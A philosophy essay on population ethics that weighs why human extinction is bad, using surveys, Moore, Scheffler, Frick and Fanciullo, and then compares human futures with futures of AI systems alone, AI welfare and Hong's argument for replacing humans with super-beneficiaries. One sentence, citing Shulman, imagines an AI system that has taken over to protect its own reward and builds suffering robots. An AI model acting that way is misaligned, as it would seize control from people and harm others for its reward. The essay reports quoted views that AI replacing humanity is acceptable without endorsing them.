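In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to 1,251 British adults. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", dropped the reference to nuclear war, and had the smaller catastrophe kill 80 per cent of people instead of 99, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and 100 per cent dying. The researchers describe participants who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

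Each participant saw one of five versions. Besides the standard version, there was one about zebras, one in which the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and one with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" version, humanity, if it survived, would recover and live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the standard and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

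| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad. On the standard version, Parfit's guess about most people was right. Replacing killing with sterilisation raised the share clearly in Britain, but the smaller rise in the United States was not statistically significant. Most people in both countries still chose the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent. But the sterilisation is involuntary and would frustrate everyone who wanted children, so we cannot infer from these answers how people would judge Last Generation.

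The utopia results are the hardest to fit with a necessitarian view. The people who would enjoy the utopia are contingent, so the promise of their happiness should make almost no difference, yet it changed the majority answer in all three samples of ordinary people. The utopia version changed more than the quality of later lives, so these results don't establish that most people accept something like the total view once they picture a good future. It guaranteed a recovery that the standard version left open. On the total view, if the recovery is poor, the loss from peace to near-extinction can be greater than the loss from near-extinction to extinction. Participants were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and some may have been responding to that loss.

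The percentages also leave out everyone who gave a different ranking at the start, who made up 17 per cent of the British participants and 34 per cent of the Oxford students in the standard version. Some of them may have thought extinction better than a world with a fifth of its people left, which is also a view about whole worlds.

Schubert and colleagues suspect that many people fail to think about the long term, and that more would find extinction uniquely bad on reflection. The effect of the reminder supports this, and people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder persuaded only about half of the British sample and fewer of the Americans. In a separate survey, 183 Americans rated whether a happy person's coming into existence makes the world better. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7,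 close to the midpoint, so they do not seem firmly committed either to neutrality or to its denial.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people about extinction without comparing it to near-extinction. They found that 69 per cent of 185 Americans and 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Between 6 and 10 per cent in each country thought it would be good, and the rest said neither. A second American sample of 251 gave similar answers. In the 2019 survey, 78 per cent of Americans called extinction bad, but they could choose only between "bad" and "not bad", so the lower 2026 figures are not evidence that opinions have shifted.

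Most participants pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought the painless one was bad too. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the pain of those who die, the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. These answers suggest that many people object to more than the harm to the living. They don't show that the objection is about lost happiness, since someone can regret the loss of human progress without caring how many happy people there will be.

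People can also call an outcome bad without being willing to give up other things to prevent it. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When the second American sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The researchers then tried to change these priorities by having participants first consider a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability at which participants said extinction should become the top priority from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but it didn't change their actual priorities. Training in expected value didn't change them either.

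People's greater concern for those already alive could explain the low ranking, but the researchers note that they did not closely examine how much greater it is. The later experiments described extinction as everyone being killed, so a necessitarian could also want to prevent it for the sake of the living. To find out whether people prefer Peace to Last Generation, a survey would have to remove the killing and ask what they would give up for humanity to continue.

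## Caring about a world one will never see

People who would give something up so that humanity continues are mostly thinking of a future they will not live to see. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore considers an extreme case, two worlds that no human being could ever live in and nobody will ever see. One contains whatever we most admire on Earth, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, in such proportions that nothing jars. The other is a single heap of filth. Moore asks whether it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist.

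He was replying to Henry Sidgwick, whose *Methods of Ethics* he quotes at length. Sidgwick held that, apart from qualities of human beings, nothing seems good on reflection "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He thought no one would consider it rational to aim at natural beauty that nobody could contemplate. He explained apparent disagreement by noting that an artist may devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who will look at them, and a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. But he expected that people who saw the alternatives clearly would generally agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only so far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human life.

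Moore grants that such a choice will almost certainly never arise, that in real choices some effect on conscious beings should always come before mere beauty, and that his beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. He asks us to admit only that, if no greater good were attainable, it would be better in itself for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one. We would then have a reason, and in Moore's opinion a duty, to produce it. One imaginable case is enough for his argument, because Sidgwick had excluded everything outside human existence from the ultimate end.

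The test has two problems. Moore removes only human observers, but Sidgwick had allowed for other kinds of consciousness, so we should remove the deer and the birds as well. It is also hard to imagine the heap of filth without imagining ourselves next to it, and some of our aversion may come from that. Moore himself changed his mind. In *Ethics*, published nine years later, he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some consciousness.

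Someone could also choose the beautiful world without making the concession. If she had to press one of two buttons, she might press the one for the mountains because she prefers a universe with mountains, without thinking that her choice makes anything better. On the strong person-affecting view it does not, since neither world is better for anyone. Her preference alone does not establish the duty Moore argues for, because that duty depends on a claim about goodness.

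### A world without successors

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, examines what people care about rather than what is good. By "the afterlife" he means only that other people will go on living after we die. In his doomsday scenario, you will live a normal life span, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Few of us would dismiss this on the grounds that we will not be there. Nor would we weigh the end of all joy and friendship against the end of all torture and oppression before deciding whether to be upset.

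Scheffler thinks many activities would also seem less worthwhile if everyone else were going to die soon after us. Cancer research is one example, because success may be a long way off and its value lies in helping large numbers of people over a long period. Many researchers work cheerfully on a cure they don't expect to see, but they might find the work pointless in that case.

Doomsday kills people we love, which is enough to explain much of our horror at it. So Scheffler turns to a second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live a normal lifespan. In the novel, people lose interest in long-term projects and even in books, food and sex. Scheffler does not insist on these details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would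 lose confidence in the value of many of their activities and see less reason to engage in them.

Scheffler draws a surprising conclusion about egoism. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and nobody treats this as an emergency. In the infertile world, the living have the same lifespans as in ours, but no new people are born. If we would find that world catastrophic and ours tolerable, then in some respects the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

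The last people's dismay could instead be self-interested, since they would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler replies that it would persist even if robots provided all the care they needed. Perhaps people would be upset because they had expected humanity to go on. Scheffler doubts this too, and suggests that a generation that grew up knowing it was the last might lack confidence in its activities from the start. A lack of some mineral in our diet could also make everything seem pointless, though we would not conclude that the mineral matters more to us than our own lives. But the deficiency would only *cause* our loss of interest, whereas the end of humanity would strike us as a *reason* for it.

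Scheffler admits that he is speculating and that the novel has no special authority. The infertility is also involuntary. People who had all chosen to be the last, as in Last Generation, might find it easier to enjoy the time they had.

### Harm to the living, or concern for the future itself

If the conjecture is true even of people who choose to be the last, the figure of 100 for each life in Last Generation looks too high. Suppose 30 of those points come from projects that depend on a human future, and half of that value is lost without one. Each living person then has 85, less than the 95 they would have in Continuation, so a necessitarian should now favour Continuation by 80 billion units.

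On one reading of Scheffler, the end of humanity would harm people who exist anyway, by depressing them or by making their work less valuable. A person-affecting view can count both harms, and so can contractualism, which judges an act by the objections individuals could reasonably make to it.

On another reading, the living care about the future for its own sake, and their distress is a sign of this concern rather than what they care about. Counting only their welfare may then leave out most of what they would say they had lost.

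Scheffler describes a choice that helps to separate these readings. An all-powerful being offers to restore our sense that our activities matter, either by giving humanity a future again or by giving us a drug that makes us falsely believe it has one. If all that mattered were how the living feel, the drug would do just as well. Scheffler expects us to think it would not, and he infers that we take the value of many activities to depend on later generations actually existing. Whether we are right is a separate question. He thinks it implausible that cancer research would keep its full value if humanity were about to disappear, but he is less sure about purely intellectual work.

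Refusing the drug doesn't settle which reading is correct. A researcher who takes it will spend thirty happy years on a cure that nobody will ever use. Many people would say that her life has gone worse than she thinks, and that is still a harm to *her*. To isolate concern for the future itself, we have to suppose that she loses nothing overall. She might give up the research and find other things to do, such as caring for friends, that make her life just as good. It would still make sense for her to be sorry that humanity is ending. A necessitarian who adds up welfare would count only the unpleasantness of that sorrow.

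Scheffler holds that the afterlife matters to us in both ways. He also notices that it would matter to us even if there were none. Cancer research may stop mattering in the infertile world, but people there would still mind that humanity was about to end. That fits the second reading well.

The philosopher Toby Handfield gives the attachments of the living an even larger role. He argues that the main reasons to prolong our species will be partial, arising from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects them eventually to favour hastening the end. Our descendants could then face a conflict between what they owe to one another and an impartial duty to let the species die out. If he is right, a view that attends to particular people may still provide reasons to continue the species after an impersonal view no longer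 does.

### Whether getting the distant world is a benefit

The childless woman of seventy would benefit from humanity's survival after her death if every satisfied desire were good for the person who had it. Parfit tests this idea in *Reasons and Persons* by imagining a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her fears of failing. He comes to want very much for her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again. In an appendix, he imagines wanting a similar stranger to recover from a disease that doctors believe is fatal. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. If the idea were right, the recovery would still make his own life go better. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

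One alternative he discussed, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life, but it doesn't require a person to be alive when the desire succeeds or fails. A parent may want to have given her children a good start. If their lives go badly after her death because of mistakes she made, she has failed at something she cared about, and on this theory her life was worse for it.

The cancer researcher can make the same kind of claim. She wanted her own work to help end a disease, and it won't if humanity dies out next year. The woman of seventy has a weaker claim. If she has done nothing in particular for humanity's survival, her preference resembles Parfit's hope for the stranger, and satisfying it probably does not benefit her. It might if she had spent her career tracking asteroids. The theory gives no clear answer for cases between these. For example, someone who has sung in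 a village choir all her life may want the choir to survive her, and we could describe that as a desire about her own life or about other people's.

Some writers call preferences about how others live *meddling preferences*. One argument gives these preferences a far greater role than Parfit did. It starts from the idea that no deep fact makes a girl of fifteen and a woman of fifty the same person. On this view, there are only moments of experience, connected by memories and habits, which we group into people for convenience. If so, perhaps we should apply the person-affecting view to the moments.

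Suppose a teenager could become either a computer scientist or a fighter pilot, and would not enjoy being a pilot. Her dissatisfied moments as a pilot and her contented moments as a computer scientist would each exist in only one of the two possible histories. If nothing benefits by coming into existence, none of these later moments is better off because she chose well. But the moment of choice exists in both histories, and at that moment she may *want* to be a computer scientist. Satisfying this desire is the only benefit left. So all value would come from meddling preferences, including those people have about their own later selves. Joy would be good only because somebody had wanted it to occur, and a later moment of torture would be just as good if somebody had wanted that instead.

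This is very hard to believe, and one could reasonably take it as evidence against the person-affecting view or against applying it to moments. The practical results would be less strange than the theory. Most people want long and happy lives for themselves and care somewhat about others, so we would give existing people more weight than future people, but not infinitely more. The argument is also a problem for the Success Theory. If the boundary between one person and another is only a convenient way of grouping moments, we can hardly use the distinction between desires about my life and desires about other lives to determine which desires benefit me. The woman's wish for humanity to continue would then be the same kind of desire as her wish for a comfortable old age.

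### Whether a society should count these preferences

A government that tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible has to decide whether to count a person's preferences about a world she will never see. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that it should not. He distinguished *personal preferences*, which concern what the person herself will enjoy or have, from *external preferences*, which concern what other people will get.

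Suppose a town has money for either a swimming pool or a theatre, and some residents who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin thought that if the town counts these votes, it counts the swimmers' interests twice, once through their own votes and again through their admirers' votes. The theatregoers lose because fewer people care about them. He also considered worse cases, such as one where many citizens want scarce medicine to go to white patients ahead of black patients who need it more. Adding up everyone's preferences could then favour giving it to the white patients. Adding up preferences was appealing because it treated people as equals, and Dworkin thought that counting external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, undermines that equal treatment.

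If personal preferences follow welfare, his rule leaves nobody to count in favour of Continuation over Last Generation. Everyone alive would have a personal preference for Last Generation. Even if all of them would gladly give up their five points for Continuation, the government would have to ignore that willingness, because it concerns the lives of others. The later generations cannot vote.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that there is no double counting. A neighbour who votes for the pool casts one vote of her own, whatever her reason. If the town discarded it because she was thinking of someone else, it would give her less than an equal say.

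The reply is even stronger when the preference is for humanity to continue. In the pool case, the swimmers' own votes are already in the total. The people who would live in Continuation have no votes there, so the living cannot be adding a second vote to theirs.

The medicine case is still troubling despite Hart's point. The objectionable part seems to be that citizens want others to have less because of their race, and excluding every external preference is a very broad response to that. We could exclude only the preferences that express contempt. Wanting humanity to last does not express contempt for anybody, although wanting the future to belong only to one's own nation might, and a preference for one's own species is harder to classify. Even if a government should count the woman's preference, it need not count it as part of her *welfare*. It could count it as her opinion about what her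 society should do.

### Humanity as something to conserve

The woman may think her neighbour is overlooking something valuable when he chooses Last Generation. Frick's *On the survival of humanity* would support her, because it claims that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and therefore worth sustaining.

Frick's claim depends on distinguishing values we should promote from values whose bearers we should protect. Someone who values a language properly will not want it to die out, but need not want it to have as many speakers as possible. But in a note, Frick credits Christine Korsgaard with the observation that we can fully appreciate a concert without wanting it to go on. He suggests that we *savour* things like concerts and *cherish* things that could last. Humanity, like a species or a culture, could last for a long time with adequate care.

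This allows Frick to defend the Asymmetry and still object to extinction. In his view, the happiness of future people gives us no reason to create them, but the value of humanity gives us a reason to make sure that there are *some* people. Over a million years, a modest population might satisfy that reason as well as an enormous one. Those who hold the strong person-affecting view cannot accept this, because humanity is not a person and its value, as Frick understands it, is not a benefit to anyone. On a weak view, the value of humanity could be one of the impersonal values to weigh against benefits to particular people.

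Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that the concept of humanity is harder to define than it seems, and that whether and how we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we take it to mean. That in turn depends on what we value about humans. Someone who values our capacity for reasoning and someone who values the biological species may disagree about whether humanity has survived.

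Other philosophers appeal to different values. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard suggest that we have obligations to people in the past who made great sacrifices for later generations. Those sacrifices will not have been worthwhile if there are no later generations, or if their lives are not worth living. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity could explain why extinction is bad.

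### Fanciullo's objection

On all these views, something besides the welfare of future people matters. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) calls them "additional value" views and argues that they face problems when the additional value conflicts with welfare. He prefers to explain the badness of extinction entirely by the good lives it would prevent.

None of the philosophers Fanciullo criticises thinks humanity should survive at any cost. Frick, for example, says that humanity's value gives us a reason to ensure that it flourishes, not that it "grimly soldiers on". If every future life would be miserable, with no chance of improvement, it would be better for the present generation to be the last. Fanciullo assumes that these philosophers would say the same if every future life were only slightly too bad to be worth living, but would prefer survival if every life were just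 barely worth living.

He then moves between the last two futures by changing one life at a time. His futures contain an indefinite number of people, but the steps are easier to follow with a trillion. Here, a life that is barely worth living counts for 1, and one that is barely not worth living counts for −1.

| Future | Lives worth 1 | Lives worth −1 | Total welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All barely good | 1 trillion | 0 | 1 trillion |
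| Evenly balanced | 500 billion | 500 billion | 0 |
| One life past the balance | 500 billion minus 1 | 500 billion plus 1 | −2 |
| All barely bad | 0 | 1 trillion | −1 trillion |

If only welfare counts, survival is better than extinction when the good in future lives outweighs the bad, and worse when the bad outweighs the good. If humanity has additional value, survival should also be better when the two are equal. The difficulty begins when one more bad life makes the bad outweigh the good.

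Frick could say that this third future is not better than extinction, since it contains more misery than happiness. Fanciullo replies that humanity's final value would then count for almost nothing, because changing a single life from barely good to barely bad would cancel it. If Frick says instead that this future is still better than extinction, his answer must change somewhere between it and the future where every life is bad, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to say where.

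Frick could also say that the third future and extinction are *imprecisely equal*. Similarly, we may think that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and that one more paper by Einstein would not have made him so. Humanity's value and the welfare of individuals are different kinds of thing, so perhaps they too can be compared only roughly. Fanciullo thinks this only moves the problem. If the future in which all the lives are bad is definitely worse than extinction, there must be a first future that is definitely worse, and choosing any particular one seems arbitrary.

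He does not claim to have refuted these views, since there may be a fact about how much humanity's survival is worth even though we cannot discover it. He concludes only that we should be suspicious of the additional value, especially when a simpler view gives clear answers throughout.

His first reply to Frick seems too quick. Humanity's value could be large but present only when total welfare is not negative. It would then rarely decide whether a future is better than extinction when nothing else is at stake, but keeping humanity going usually requires someone to sacrifice something. Suppose only 100 million people live after the present generation in Continuation, each with a welfare of 95. They add 9.5 billion units to the 760 billion of the living, for a total of 769.5 billion, compared with 800 billion in Last Generation. If humanity's survival is worth a further 100 billion, Continuation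 is better despite the loss of 30.5 billion, so the value of survival is not tiny.

The charge of arbitrariness is more serious. If humanity's survival is worth 100 billion units, then in Fanciullo's series survival stops being better than extinction when 550 billion of the trillion lives are bad. Nothing about humanity seems to explain why the figure should be 550 billion rather than 510 or 700 billion. But almost any two values that can conflict raise the same problem. Nobody can say in a principled way how many injuries a city should risk to save a cathedral, and we do not usually infer that the cathedral is worthless. Frick explicitly takes no position on how strong the reasons to preserve humanity are, which leaves his view incomplete but not obviously false.

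The simpler view also has drawbacks. As Clifton points out, a dystopia can contain more net happiness than a utopia, for instance because many more people live in it. If extinction is bad only because of the happiness it prevents, losing the dystopia would be worse than losing the utopia, yet most of us care much more about losing the utopia.

Frick should worry most about a future in which 540 billion people have lives not worth living and 460 billion have lives barely worth living. If humanity's survival is worth 100 billion units, that future is better than extinction, because total welfare is 80 billion units below zero. Defending this conclusion to the 540 billion would mean telling them that their lives are part of a good outcome because humanity still exists. Frick can avoid this by giving humanity's survival value only if total welfare is not negative, but then a change in one life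 could cause a sudden drop in value.

Fanciullo's argument has little force against the woman if she claims only to have a preference. Her ranking must also change somewhere in the series, but she doesn't need a principle to determine where. She may stop wanting humanity to continue when a tenth of later lives would be wretched, while her sister would put the limit at a third. Neither has to be measuring anything correctly, any more than two bidders at an auction do. Nobody can exploit the woman as long as she keeps to one ranking from choice to choice.

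She does need a better answer if she can bring such a future about. The people with wretched lives could complain that she knew what their lives would be like and created them anyway. She could not answer them by saying that she had always wanted humanity to last.

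## A human future compared with a future of AI systems alone

So far, the alternative to humanity's survival has been a world with no humans and nothing in their place. But AI systems might outlast humanity, and the woman of seventy would then have to ask whether she wanted humanity to last or only *something* to last.

This section compares four futures. In Human Future, a trillion people live after the present generation, 990 billion with lives worth 95 and 10 billion with wretched lives worth −100, as in Peace. In AI Flourishing, people have no more children, and ten trillion AI systems follow them. These systems have welfare, with good and wretched lives at the same levels and in the same proportions as in Human Future. In Disneyland, AI systems trade, build and do research just as much, but have no experiences and no welfare. In Nothing Left, neither humans nor AI systems remain. We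 leave out animals and assume for now that everyone alive today lives out a life worth 95 in all four futures, so that violent deaths don't affect the comparison.

The table gives the values in billions of units and adds two people's rankings. The woman wants humans to continue or, failing that, somebody to have a good life. An engineer wants the universe to contain as much intelligence as possible, in any form.

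| Future | Total view | Necessitarian view | Strong person-affecting view | Simple Asymmetry | The woman | The engineer |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| Human Future | 93,810 | 760 | no better than the others | −240 | 1st | 3rd |
| AI Flourishing | 931,260 | 760 | no better than the others | −9,240 | 2nd | joint 1st |
| Disneyland | 760 | 760 | no better than the others | 760 | joint 3rd | joint 1st |
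| Nothing Left | 760 | 760 | no better than the others | 760 | joint 3rd | 4th |

On the total view, AI Flourishing is about ten times as good as Human Future, but only because ten times as many beings live in it. With a trillion AI systems instead of ten trillion, the two futures would be equally good. The simple Asymmetry ranks AI Flourishing last because it has the most wretched lives. Mogensen's reply to Holtug would weaken this to the claim that AI Flourishing is not better than an empty future.

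The necessitarian ranks all four futures equally, and would do so even if all ten trillion AI systems were in agony. On the strong view, too, none of the four futures is better than another. Adopting a person-affecting view to protect humanity from replacement would therefore protect only the humans who already exist.

The engineer has real counterparts. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion essay hostile to successionism, quotes the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, who thinks that people seeking more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". His advice is for people who already have that aim. The computer scientist Rich Sutton went further when asked about AI causing human extinction. He said it would be OK if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, which is a claim about impersonal goodness.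 A total utilitarian could agree with Sutton about AI Flourishing but would see no value in Disneyland, which the engineer likes as much as AI Flourishing.

The essay recommends Eigenism, a view on which we weight our care for others by how closely connected we are to them. Eigenism is supposed to rule out replacement, but a fixed weight fails to do so if the AI systems have enough welfare. In the table, later AI systems have ten times the total welfare of later humans, so Human Future ranks first only if an AI system's welfare has less than a tenth of the weight of a future human's. If the AI systems had a thousand times the welfare, the weight would have to be below a thousandth.

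The woman also has to decide what counts as human. Mogensen suggests that someone who wants to conserve what exists will probably require descendants to be mentally and physically similar to people now, which would exclude radically alien ones. Someone who cares more about which values govern the future might accept very strange successors, as long as each step from us to them was a change for good reasons. AI systems could conceivably qualify as successors of this second kind. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks whether the "us" whose survival is at risk could include superintelligent AI systems. If it could, the woman might regard AI Flourishing as a way for humanity to continue.

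### A Disneyland with no children

The third future is named after a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which the blog essay *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes and discusses. Bostrom imagines a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but without any being who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children".

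This future would come about through competition among billions or trillions of digital agents that work for a living and can edit their own minds. Any agent that spent resources on something unproductive would lose to one that didn't, so love, art and hobbies would disappear. In the essay's interpretation, Bostrom worries that consciousness might disappear in the same way.

This depends on unconscious systems being able to do the same work at least as efficiently. If the most efficient way of planning or learning also produces experience, competition would preserve it. In a part labeled "total crackpottery", the essay adds a small hope that patterns in such an economy might evolve into new living things, as chemistry once did, so the world would not stay uninhabited.

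People who agree on the welfare figures can still disagree about whether Disneyland or Nothing Left is better. Someone who agrees with Moore about unseen beauty might think Disneyland better if its machines make magnificent things. The woman could reasonably prefer bare rock if the thought of machines trading forever on nobody's behalf depressed her.

Bostrom's description excludes both consciousness and morally significant welfare, but a being might be able to have welfare without having experiences. If so, a civilisation of unconscious machines could belong in the second row of the table.

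### Whether AI systems could be welfare subjects

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly human capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20 per cent chance that they would exist by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance that they would exist by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contained too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

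Participants disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive overall, though they leaned slightly towards thinking it would. Some thought designers would aim for well-being, or that digital minds would modify themselves to be happier. Others expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. AI systems could also fare badly in an AI-only future. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* summarises an interview in which Shulman imagines an AI system that has taken over to protect its own reward. It may build mining robots that suffer whenever they miss a speck of dust, if such robots are convenient for that purpose. The value in the second row could therefore be very negative.

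Some philosophers think AI systems with well-being may already be within reach. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini consider language agents, which combine a language model with other software that lets the system store memories and make plans. They argue from leading theories of belief, desire and well-being that language agents have well-being. On a desire theory of well-being, for instance, a system that has desires is better off when it gets what it wants. They don't claim to have proved their conclusion, but they think the uncertainty alone should change how we treat such systems.

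A critic of the argument can deny that language agents have real desires, or accept the desires and deny that satisfying them benefits anyone. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories do not imply that any current system has well-being. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, argues that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have not adequately defended the claim that AI agents can have welfare without consciousness. A weaker claim about future systems is easier to defend. According to MINT's research review *AI Welfare*, Moret argued in 2025 that on all three kinds of theory, the probability that advanced AI systems are welfare subjects is too high to neglect.

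Several other philosophers separate moral standing from experience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reports that Ladak thinks sufficiently complex preferences and goals may give an AI system moral standing whether or not it is conscious, and that Bradley and Saad find it plausible that AI systems could matter morally without being capable of consciousness. Shulman also emphasizes desires, and thinks we should be troubled if beings are working against their will or deeply regret existing, even while we remain confused about consciousness. Most participants in the 2025 survey doubted that a computer system could have welfare without experience. But Caviola and Saad noticed that participants made little use of the published arguments in their answers, so the majority's doubt is weak evidence against those arguments.

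An example from Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) is a harder test for the preference view. A digital mind could have preferences that are trivial to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Suppose engineers give this preference to every machine in Disneyland. If any satisfied preference is a benefit, they have turned Disneyland into a future full of benefits without changing anything else that happens in it, which is very hard to believe.

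A defender could count only preferences that the agent endorses, or that guide much of what it does. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet such requirements too. But the line between AI Flourishing and Disneyland would then depend on which requirements we choose. Requiring consciousness gives a clearer line, but makes it much harder to tell which side a given machine falls on.

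Another response is to decide whom to care for on some basis other than welfare. *Against AI Welfare* (2025) argues that we should care for living beings before AI systems, and proposes a "Precarity Guideline" that does not depend on a being's potential for suffering. Someone who accepted this priority could favour living beings without first establishing what AI systems can feel.

### Super-beneficiaries

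In the table, AI systems are assumed to live no better than humans. Shulman and Bostrom think AI systems could live far better than humans with the same resources. They use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and *super-patient* for one whose interests would count for more than a human's because of its higher moral status.

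They describe nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Some involve energy use and speed. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would yield 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware might also live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Others involve the quality of experience. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers could give digital minds pleasures as strong as those pains. Digital minds could also have preferences that take fewer resources to satisfy, as with the fourteen stars, or more knowledge and deeper friendships than any human.

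Some of these paths matter only on particular theories of welfare, but others, such as a lower cost of living, matter on almost any view on which digital minds have moral status. Speed may be the most doubtful path, since not everyone agrees that more subjective years make a life proportionately better.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that rapid copying, one of the paths to super-beneficiaries, does not fit the definition of a super-beneficiary as an individual who benefits more than any human could, because copying only produces more individuals. The distinction makes no difference on the total view, but it matters to anyone who thinks that many small claims cannot add up to outweigh one large one. Such a person could favour a human over a million ordinary digital minds and still have to favour a single extraordinary digital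 mind over that human.

Person-affecting views imply no duty to create digital minds, and they give a reason not to if doing so would harm people who will exist anyway. But some versions of the Asymmetry require the future's total welfare to stay above zero. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a view might make it important to create very happy digital minds to offset the misery of others.

### The replacement argument

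In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Hong gives a step-by-step argument for replacing humanity with super-beneficiaries, though he does not endorse its conclusion. He starts from the judgement that sacrificing all of humanity to such beings would be wrong even if total welfare rose, and asks which theories of value are consistent with that judgement.

He assumes that the resources that support one happy human could instead support 10 super-beneficiaries ("supers"), each with 100 times the human's welfare. Under his principle of Beneficent Replacement, swapping one happy human for 10 supers always makes the population better. If we start with 100 humans and apply the principle repeatedly, each population is better than the one before. Betterness is transitive, so the last population, which has no humans, is the best in the series.

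The table follows the series, with each human's welfare at 1 and each super's at 100. The prioritarian column represents the view that welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Each entry in that column is the sum of the square roots of individual welfare levels, so a super counts for 10 rather than 100.

| Population | Total | Average | Prioritarian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 humans | 100 | 1 | 100 |
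| 99 humans, 10 supers | 1,099 | 10.1 | 199 |
| 50 humans, 500 supers | 50,050 | 91 | 5,050 |
| 1,000 supers | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Each swap removes someone with a welfare of 1 and adds ten beings with a welfare of 100 each. This raises total welfare by 999, prioritarian value by 99, and average welfare as well. A prioritarian who gave no value to welfare above the best human level would still approve, because ten beings at that level count for more than one.

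A weak person-affecting view permits each swap. The supers do not benefit compared with never existing, so the swap is no improvement in person-affecting terms. But it can be an improvement overall because it greatly increases welfare, just as Conservation can be better than Depletion.

The strong view rejects Beneficent Replacement because no particular individual is better off after a swap. This doesn't mean the populations are equally good. Suppose the first swap creates a being whom Hong calls Super Siri. The strong view can't rank the new population above or below the original humans, however happy she is. But a population in which she has 100 times more welfare is better than one in which she has less, so they can't both be as good as the original. The strong view avoids this contradiction by calling the new and original populations incomparable, as with Omar's three worlds.

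Incomparability blocks the argument for replacement but gives no argument against it. Hong adds that if creating a happy super doesn't improve the world, creating a happy human doesn't either, so person-affecting views give no reason to prefer human descendants. Someone who values humanity for its own sake, as Frick does, can reject Beneficent Replacement. Hong allows that such a person may be right, but he wants to show that people who think only welfare matters can also reject Beneficent Replacement.

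### Group prioritarianism

His proposal, *group prioritarianism*, applies the prioritarian idea to groups. We add up the welfare of all humans, add up the welfare of all supers, and apply a function to each sum so that further welfare counts for less when a group already has a great deal. The value of the world is the sum of the two results.

Hong motivates this with ordinary cases, such as a choice between building a nature reserve that lets 100 polar bears live well and building a shopping mall that gives 1,000 humans a small benefit but destroys the bears' habitat. Many people would choose the reserve even if the mall produced more total welfare. Hong thinks we may be responding to the welfare of polar bears as a group. The value of biodiversity could explain this judgement equally well, so the case supports his view only if we already want to explain everything by welfare.

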